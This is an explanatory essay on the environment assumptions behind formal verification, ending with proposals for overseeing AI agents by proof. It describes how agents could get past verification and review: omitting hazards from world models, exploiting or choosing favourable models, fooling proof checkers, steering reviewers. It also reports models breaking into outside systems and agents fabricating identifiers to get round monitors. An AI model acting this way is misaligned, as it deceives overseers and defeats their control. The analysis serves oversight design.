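Cryspen's libcrux is a partly verified cryptographic library. In November 2025, the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that it generated different public keys from the same seed on two Arm-based computers, according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). The library normally computes hashes with a special processor instruction. It had an unverified fallback for processors without this instruction, and the fallback passed the wrong arguments. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) lists incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures as the consequences.

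In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) takes responsibility for the mistake and explains that the fallback never ran on the modern Arm machines used for testing. Bhargavan also states that nobody had found a bug in the library's verified code. Symbolic Software, a security firm in open dispute with Cryspen, rejected that claim in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), where "CE Labs" refers to Cryspen.

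The firm's Nadim Kobeissi later extended the list in *Verification Theatre* (2026), which describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four, which included a wrong constant and a false proof, were in specifications and proofs. Both sides locate most of the faults outside the proofs, but they disagree about whether the proofs themselves contained any.

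One of the faults in hpke-rs broke the same assumption as the Wi-Fi attack. The library counted messages with a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. From then on, the library would reuse nonces.

In another recent case, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent then tested a copy without the proofs on about 106 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code but found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run.

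To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. It computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes for data that may be far longer. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false declared size can trigger the error. The agent also crashed the program through its archive reader, for which nobody had written proofs.

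### Testing assumptions before use

When a proof cannot cover a component, engineers can run a conformance test, which compares the component's behaviour with its model. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit called PK to do this. Its test programs connect directly to Verdi's shim layer, without the verified code, and check the assumptions that code makes, for example that messages between servers arrive intact and that a server can restore its log after a crash. Another program imitates awkward but permitted environment behaviour by duplicating or reordering packets, or by interrupting a disk write.

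PK also tests specifications by disabling parts of a program and verifying it again. If the modified program still passes, the specification may be too weak. In IronFleet, changing seven lines disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still passed.

The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. This is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs it would find, because Fonseca and colleagues designed it around the ones they had already found.

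A conformance test also covers only the conditions that someone thought to try. Cryspen tested libcrux on Arm processors, but not on one that needed the fallback. Similarly, measuring the braking robot's grip in a warehouse doesn't show how well it will grip the lobby's tiles.

### Monitoring assumptions during use

A run-time monitor keeps comparing the system and its surroundings with the model while the system operates. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such a monitor from the verified model. The monitor sits between the controller and the actuators, the parts that act on the physical world. If the controller's decisions or the sensor readings do not fit the model, the monitor starts a fallback action. A theorem prover establishes that the safety proof applies to the current run as long as the monitor's conditions hold.

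Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. If x is the current level, m the maximum level and ε the longest time between decisions, the controller may choose any flow f for which

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The model assumes that the level then changes at exactly the rate f.

Suppose the tank can hold 10 litres and contains 9, and the controller makes a decision every 2 seconds. The maximum permitted flow is (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.6, the monitor blocks the decision before the valve moves. If it chooses 0.2, the tank should contain 9.4 litres after 2 seconds. A reading of 9.6 would mean that water is also coming in from somewhere else, at 0.1 litres per second. The monitor would then start the fallback, such as draining the tank at 1 litre per second, which would keep the tank from overflowing.

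But if the controller had chosen 0.5, which the model permits, the extra inflow would have raised the total to 10.2 litres by the next reading, and the tank would have overflowed before the monitor could react. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains the difference between the two kinds of alarm. A fallback can always recover from a bad decision that has not yet reached the actuators, because it can discard the decision, but a departure from the physical model becomes visible only through its effects.

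Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety after an alarm only if there is a known limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. In the tank, a limit of 0.1 litres per second on stray inflow would let the designer leave 0.2 litres of spare room. Without such a limit, the fallback is only a best effort.

Mitsch and colleagues used the method on their models of ground robots. These models cannot serve directly as monitors because they contain differential equations and leave some choices open, so the prover converts them into conditions that the robot can check as it drives. Older "Simplex" monitors work similarly, but *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that ModelPlex monitors check compliance with the whole model as well as the safety of the controls.

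Monitoring discourages overly strong assumptions, because the environment can violate them in more ways and so trigger more alarms. The assumption "false" would trigger an alarm immediately. But a monitor derived from the model checks only the model's variables, so it misses anything the model omits. For the robot carrying soup, it would check position and speed but not whether the soup had spilled.

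An alarm is also useless if the system disregards it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models whose testers had told them they were in a simulation. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broke into outside systems. A false statement about the environment shaped what they did, although the incidents involved no formal proof.

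### Alarms that come too late or never

Suppose the braking robot has a monitor that checks its speed every 0.1 seconds. The robot is driving at 2 m/s when it detects an obstacle 1 m ahead and brakes at once. If the floor allowed the assumed deceleration of 4 m/s², the robot's speed after 0.1 seconds would be at most 1.6 m/s. On the floor that allows only 1.5 m/s², the monitor measures 1.85 m/s and raises an alarm.

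By then the obstacle is 0.81 m away and the robot needs another 1.14 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 1 m/s. A fallback that applies the brakes has no effect, because the robot is already braking as hard as the floor allows.

The alarm would be useful if it came earlier. The robot could brake hard once on entering the lobby, while nothing is nearby, and then stay below 1.73 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within 1 m on such a floor. This would still not protect it from a wet patch further on.

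Monitors for some assumptions are almost certain to raise the alarm late. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) study a model of an automated vehicle that must stop for stationary obstacles. The model assumes that an obstacle is always far enough away for the vehicle to brake in time, so a monitor would detect a violation only when the vehicle was already too close. The assumption reasonably excludes obstacles that appear directly in front of the vehicle, which no controller could avoid. But the model also sets a new obstacle position in every control cycle. If the vehicle fails to brake, the obstacle has to move away to satisfy the assumption, so a controller that never brakes can pass verification.

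A real stationary obstacle stays where it is. A monitor would detect the violation only after the controller had made its unsafe decision and the vehicle had come closer than the assumed stopping distance. Selvaraj and colleagues give conditions on the proof that rule out this kind of model before the system is used.

All of these are safety assumptions. A monitor for a liveness assumption never raises an alarm, even when the assumption is false. If the other robot in the maze breaks down in its corner, a monitor for "the other robot eventually reaches its goal" will wait forever.

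Engineers can replace "eventually" with a deadline that a monitor can check, such as 60 seconds. However, the deadline is a stronger assumption, and a robot that takes 61 seconds violates it without doing anything wrong. An author who keeps "eventually" can also avoid the monitor, since an assumption such as "anyone in the passage eventually leaves" can be false for as long as the system runs without causing an alarm.

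### Systems that tolerate broken assumptions

An alarm leaves open what the system should do next, and the plain conditional no longer requires anything of it. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a system that receives two kinds of request, r₀ and r₁, and answers them with grants g₀ and g₁:

- Assumption: always (¬r₀ ∨ ¬r₁), so the two requests never arrive together.
- Guarantee: always ((r₀ → g₀) ∧ (r₁ → g₁) ∧ (¬g₀ ∨ ¬g₁)), so the system answers every request at once but never gives both grants together.

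If both requests ever arrive in the same step, the system may ignore every later request and still satisfy the conditional. A better system would ignore one of the two and then continue normally.

Robust synthesis searches for the better system by counting the steps in which the environment violates the assumption and the steps in which the system violates its guarantee. For the system that gives up, one violation by the environment leads to an unlimited number of its own. The better system violates its guarantee only in steps where the environment has violated the assumption. No system can do better, because the guarantee is impossible to meet when both requests arrive.

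A k-resilient system still meets its guarantees in full if at most k violations of its safety assumptions occur between periods of good behaviour long enough for it to recover. Suppose the braking robot is on a floor that does allow braking at 4 m/s², but its wheels occasionally slip for 0.1 seconds. At 2 m/s it needs 0.5 m to stop, and each slip adds at most 0.2 m. With 1 m available, it can tolerate two slips but perhaps not three.

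A synthesis program designed for resilience can plan for violated assumptions in advance, for example by making the robot drive more slowly. Recovery transitions extend a finished strategy with responses to violations from which the system can still recover, but leave the system's normal behaviour unchanged. A third method, by Topcu and colleagues, weakens the safety assumptions as much as possible before synthesis, so that fewer violations occur.

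These methods concern safety assumptions, whose violations one can count. For liveness, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness*, count how many guarantees fail when a given number of assumptions fail. Their aim is "graceful degradation", which means the system meets its guarantees as well as it can however the environment behaves.

In their example, five philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two chopsticks to eat, so neighbours cannot eat at the same time. A scheduler has to let every hungry philosopher eat eventually, assuming that anyone who is eating eventually stops. All three schedulers below satisfy this specification, but they behave differently if one philosopher never stops eating.

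| Scheduler | Philosophers who starve |
|---|---|
| One eats at a time | 4 |
| Two eat at a time, and both must finish before others start | 3 |
| Two eat at a time, and another may start when one finishes | 2 |

The last result is the best possible, because the two neighbours of the philosopher who never stops eating can never get both chopsticks. The scheduler keeps serving whoever it can, without needing to detect that the assumption has failed. This is the only option when no observation can show whether the assumption has failed.

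If the assumption is permanently false, there may be no period of good behaviour in which to recover. On the 1.5 m/s² floor, the braking robot's assumption is false whenever it brakes, so resilience to a few violations does not prevent the collision. Graceful degradation still reduces the harm. Once the assumption has failed, the plain conditional would allow the robot to release its brakes and hit the obstacle at almost 2 m/s, whereas a robot that keeps braking hits it at 1 m/s.

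## What follows for the oversight of AI agents by proof

Several researchers propose letting a powerful AI system act only after a verifier has accepted a proof that the action is safe. These proofs also rest on an environment model, so the protection depends on who writes the model. Some proposals leave part of the writing to AI, and in one the agent builds the model itself.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

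*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest proposal. The systems it proposes have three components besides the AI. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. The world model is an environment model in the sense used so far, and the safety specification is the guarantee.

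By their definition, the world model should cover every potential effect that matters to the specification and, "if feasible", over-approximate those effects conservatively. A model that did this would satisfy premise 2 of the assume-guarantee rule, so nobody could pass verification by describing an easier world. But the verifier checks the system only against the world model, so someone has to establish separately that the model is conservative.

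Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Source of its content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Assumptions implicit in the training data and code |
| 1 | Black-box simulator | Training on data |
| 2 | Learned distribution over causal models | Machine learning, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models | People or machine learning, with a full audit by human experts |
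| 4 | Verified abstractions of physical laws | Physics |
| 5 | None | The specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 means making no assumptions. The braking robot could never pass at that level, because no speed is safe on a floor without friction.

For known or controllable settings, such as aircraft control, engineers can write the model by hand. For systems that deal with people or the economy, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the model as a program. Such a model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

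One of their examples gives AI an even larger role. An AI "software engineer" replaces old code with verified code, and the world model comes from automatically inferring what the old code was meant to do. If the inference misses an input that the old code handled, the new code can pass verification and still fail on that input.

The proposal does allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least

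(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001, this gives 99% over 10 steps but 37% over 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next. But a hundred periods of 10 steps also give 37%, unless observations made along the way improve the model.

Someone also has to estimate ε, which is difficult if the AI system plans with the same model. A planner compares many plans and selects one that succeeds in the model, even if it succeeds only because the model is wrong. The model can therefore be accurate for ordinary behaviour but much less accurate for the selected plan.

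### From a gatekeeper to a toolkit

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. The programme then changed course because general AI systems were improving so quickly. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it would broaden its mathematical tools instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use them.

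Nora Ammann, the programme's director, explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools, and now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A mandatory gatekeeper could have included rules about who writes the environment model, whereas each user of a toolkit decides who writes it.

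Ammann expects AI agents to produce proofs on a scale that people cannot read. Trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit. But the programme also aims for people and AI to write world models together, with tools that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions. Its approach assumes that AI can help substantially without anyone trusting it blindly. Ammann lists how much AI can help as an open question, since it depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems are.

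### Agents that model their own surroundings

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes agents that learn their own verifiable world models. When such an agent enters unfamiliar surroundings, a language model writes a specification and a program that describes how the surroundings behave. A verifier checks the program against the specification, and the language model revises one or both. The agent then acts, collects more observations and repeats the process.

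The verifier's verdict can also serve as a training reward. If it were the only reward, it would encourage an AI system to leave out hazards, which this kind of oversight has to prevent. For example, if forklifts make a warehouse route dangerous, a program that left out the forklifts would pass verification, while an accurate program would fail.

Delgrange therefore also wants the agent to keep measuring how well its model matches the real environment. In one example, an agent that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the agent has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

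One way to do this is to keep every world model consistent with the data, and to accept a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. Where the agent has little data, many models remain possible, including some with forklifts, so a new policy is harder to accept. Existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and do not scale to general settings. Delgrange presents the whole design as a research agenda, and warns that drift in the model or the specification could amplify errors.

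An agent could also use a world model it has learned purely for prediction. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that such models usually leave operating assumptions, causes and limits unstated. A learned model may predict more collisions in poor visibility without specifying how poor it must be before the vehicle stops being safe, so a reviewer has no assumption to check.

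AI already writes models for some agent-verification tools. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-5 translated plans into diagrams of states and transitions, which a model checker then compared with a specification. The method classified plans well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.3%, but nobody had verified that the diagrams meant the same as the plans. AgentProof instead extracts a graph of the agents' workflow from the software framework that runs them, so no agent has to write it. The graph doesn't cover the world outside that workflow.

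The survey also includes a study of customer-service agents that had to follow a company's rules. A monitor blocked up to 94% of their unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some got round the blocks by making up user identifiers, which are false statements about the environment. These could also have been ordinary errors. The study tested only two open models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its result as very low.

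### Whether an honest model can be good enough

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI doubt that anyone, human or AI, can write an adequate model of an open-ended setting. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

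Andrew Dickson argues at greater length that formal verification has limits in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the guarantee covered only faults in the program, not whether the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of a Mars mission's risk of failure.

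Biology is harder still. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need to start from measurements of the particular body.

Dalrymple, Ammann and colleagues respond that a world model does not have to predict everything precisely. "The floor allows at least 1 m/s² of braking" is inexact, but it is true if the floor allows 1.5 m/s². If we ignore the reaction delay, we can still use it to prove that the robot can stop within 1 m from 1.41 m/s. The exact figure would raise that limit to 1.73 m/s, so the looser assumption makes the robot slower. If the model also had to cover ice that allows only 0.1 m/s², the limit would fall to 0.45 m/s.

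They would also model each person as a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would check them all. This can work for collisions, because a top walking speed already rules out many movements. But if an AI system gives advice and the model permits every possible reaction, the model includes readers who do something dangerous after harmless advice, and no useful system can guarantee that nobody gets hurt. Excluding those readers requires a claim about human psychology that nobody can prove. In settings like this, the critics are probably right that a model loose enough to be true cannot prove much.

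Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over a test result whose assumptions nobody has written down. But it applies only to the assumptions that appear in the model, and for the robot with the soup, threat modelling is more likely to reveal the danger than reading the model.

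The second argument is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. But its overseers would not necessarily have such a model. Although the argument gives a reason to think that a capable AI could write a good model, it gives no reason to think that the AI would do so. The AI might predict people well enough to manipulate them and still submit a simpler model in which manipulation is impossible.

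Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how much AI can help. Dickson expected it to help more with proving than with modelling, and thought major help would come only with superintelligence, if at all. This prediction was too pessimistic about proofs, since AI agents now complete thousands of lines of proof. The evidence on modelling is closer to Dickson's view. Language models can turn many programming problems into correct specifications, but those problems come with a written statement of what the inputs can be, which a warehouse lacks.

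### Narrow gateways

The dispute is easier to settle for systems that people design. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, favours this narrower use. Dalrymple and colleagues take examples from a 2023 paper by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

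Suppose a biosafety board keeps a list of permitted DNA sequences, and a small program in the synthesizer rejects any order that is not on it. The proof has to cover only the program and the synthesizer. An AI agent may submit any order, but it writes no part of the environment model. The board becomes responsible for judging whether a sequence is harmless. The drawback is that researchers must wait for approval before making anything new.

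Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson criticize a much broader proposal, in which the proof itself establishes that a sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues include both the broad and the narrow version, although a commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the proposal was only to check narrower questions. Besides the synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens, they describe an AI agent that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The critics' objection is strong against that agent but weak against a synthesizer that only has to rule out a list of pathogens.

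Even a proof about a narrow gateway relies on assumptions about the gateway's environment. Dickson asks how a user can know that the installed machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Ammann treats the same question as an open problem for proofs that pass between organisations. Someone could also order the sequence from a synthesizer that has no gateway.

If an AI system writes the proofs, the gateway must also withstand attempts to fool the proof checker. Proof assistants were developed among users who wanted to find their own mistakes, and some have features that a hostile user could exploit. For example, ACL2 lets users add trusted code, which can be used to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. The safest course is to treat the proof's author as an adversary and apply the screens for faked proofs described earlier, although those screens do not catch a false assumption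 in the theorem's statement.

### Fixing the assumptions first

Outside narrow gateways, overseers can limit what an agent gains by writing its own environment model. One option is to complete the model before the agent sees its task. A warehouse operator might record the minimum braking the floor allows and the top speed of the people and vehicles on it, then lock the file. If a proof later fails, the agent cannot delete the behaviour that made the proof fail.

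The operator will sometimes forget an assumption that is true and necessary, such as a maximum load, and then even a good controller cannot pass verification. The agent therefore needs a way to report that a task is unprovable, and someone else must decide whether to change the model. If the agent reports this often, the operator may start approving changes without much thought.

A locked environment model can still contain errors, and the agent can look for plans that exploit them, much as Tan's model exploited gaps in specifications that it could not change. Reusing the same environment model for many tasks gives an agent more chances to find such errors. Even when the environment model is locked, the agent can still make an assumption false by its actions, as the parked robot did in the maze.

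An agent can also strengthen its assumption by choosing between locked models, without editing any of them. For example, it could select a model that describes dry floors over one that describes wet floors.

### A second author

Another option is to have the environment described by a different team or AI model, which should gain nothing when the agent's proof passes. Rewarding it for finding environment behaviours that defeat the agent is also possible, but then it might invent obstacles that appear from nowhere, and no controller would pass. Counting only behaviours that someone can reproduce would prevent this, but would also exclude dangers that nobody has seen yet.

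If two authors write models A₁ and A₂, the verifier should require the guarantee under each. This is equivalent to proving it under the single assumption "A₁ or A₂", which permits everything that either author permits:

(A₁ or A₂) → G is equivalent to (A₁ → G) and (A₂ → G)

For example, if one author assumes braking of at least 4 m/s² and the other at least 1.5, joining their models with "or" gives a combined assumption of at least 1.5. Joining them with "and" would give at least 4, so one careless author would be enough to make the result unreliable. With "or", the agent can safely be one of the authors, because its contribution can only make the proof harder.

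How much a second author helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of 1/n and their failures are independent, both fail at a rate of 1/n². Two authors who each overlook one hazard in ten would therefore both overlook one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent, but one in ten if they always overlooked the same hazards.

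AI models may well share blind spots, since they learn from similar data. In the contest problem about rectangles, models from two companies left out the same promise, although that mistake was in the safer direction. Using the agent's own model as the second author is even riskier. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify the plan when asked to criticise it.

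### Making restrictions harder to add

A third arrangement lets the agent edit the environment model. If the old assumption implies the new one, the edit only adds environment behaviours, and a program can accept it automatically. Any other edit may restrict the environment, so whoever proposes it has to supply evidence. For example, the program would accept lowering the assumed braking from 4 to 1.5 m/s², but raising it from 1.5 to 4 would require evidence.

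Wang's instruction to Codex about new preconditions was an informal version of this rule. The infrastructure Ammann describes could enforce the rule more strictly. It would store models and specifications in a shared database that records every change and can reject edits submitted without a proof.

Evidence about a floor has to come from measurements instead of a proof. If a robot brakes at 300 randomly chosen places and always decelerates at 1.5 m/s² or more, we can be 95% confident that it would decelerate less than that at fewer than 1% of places, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The calculation fails if the agent chooses the places, since it may pick only dry ones.

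Estimating the rate of rare failures takes far more data. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the same test. It takes about 3 million miles to reduce that chance to 5%. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, which would make the earlier miles a poor guide to later failures.

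The rule will sometimes block restrictions that are true but hard to support, such as a supplier's promise that a part never overheats. The program also misses changes in what a symbol refers to, because it compares formulas. And if an agent writes the model from scratch, it can leave out the soup, and the program then has no earlier assumption to compare with.

### Reviewing only the assumptions

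People could leave the proofs to machines and read only the assumptions and guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people do not need to understand a proof if they trust the program that checks it, and that this program can be a few hundred lines long. Reviewers can judge each assumption without knowing what the AI system intended by it.

This works while the list is short. If a warehouse model contains 2,000 assumptions and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, one pass takes 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Assumptions that look harmless individually can also combine to exclude something important, as the two braking limits did with wet floors. The 2,000 assumptions form almost two million pairs, and an agent that keeps revising its model can create new pairs faster than anyone can read them.

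Reviewers also need to know the formal language and the warehouse. Some translation tools ask the user about ambiguous requirements, but Dantas and colleagues report that errors in meaning persist even then. According to Zou, the planner, the simulator, the run-time monitor and the written safety case may each contain a different model of the same environment, so a reviewer can approve one while the system relies on another.

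Ammann hopes that AI tools will direct reviewers to the decisions that matter most. Reviewers could be shown concrete events that the model excludes, such as a forklift entering the shortcut, which would be easier to judge than a formula. A computed weakest assumption could help by removing restrictions that the proof does not need. But if the agent, or a close copy of it, decides what the reviewer sees, it can influence the review without changing the model. Overseers could instead draw some of the excluded events at random, or have a second author choose them.

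Overseers can also reduce the amount to review by restricting what the agent can do. A robot confined to one aisle, with a physical limit on its speed, needs a much shorter environment model than one that roams the building, and the reviewer can walk the aisle and check every line of the model.
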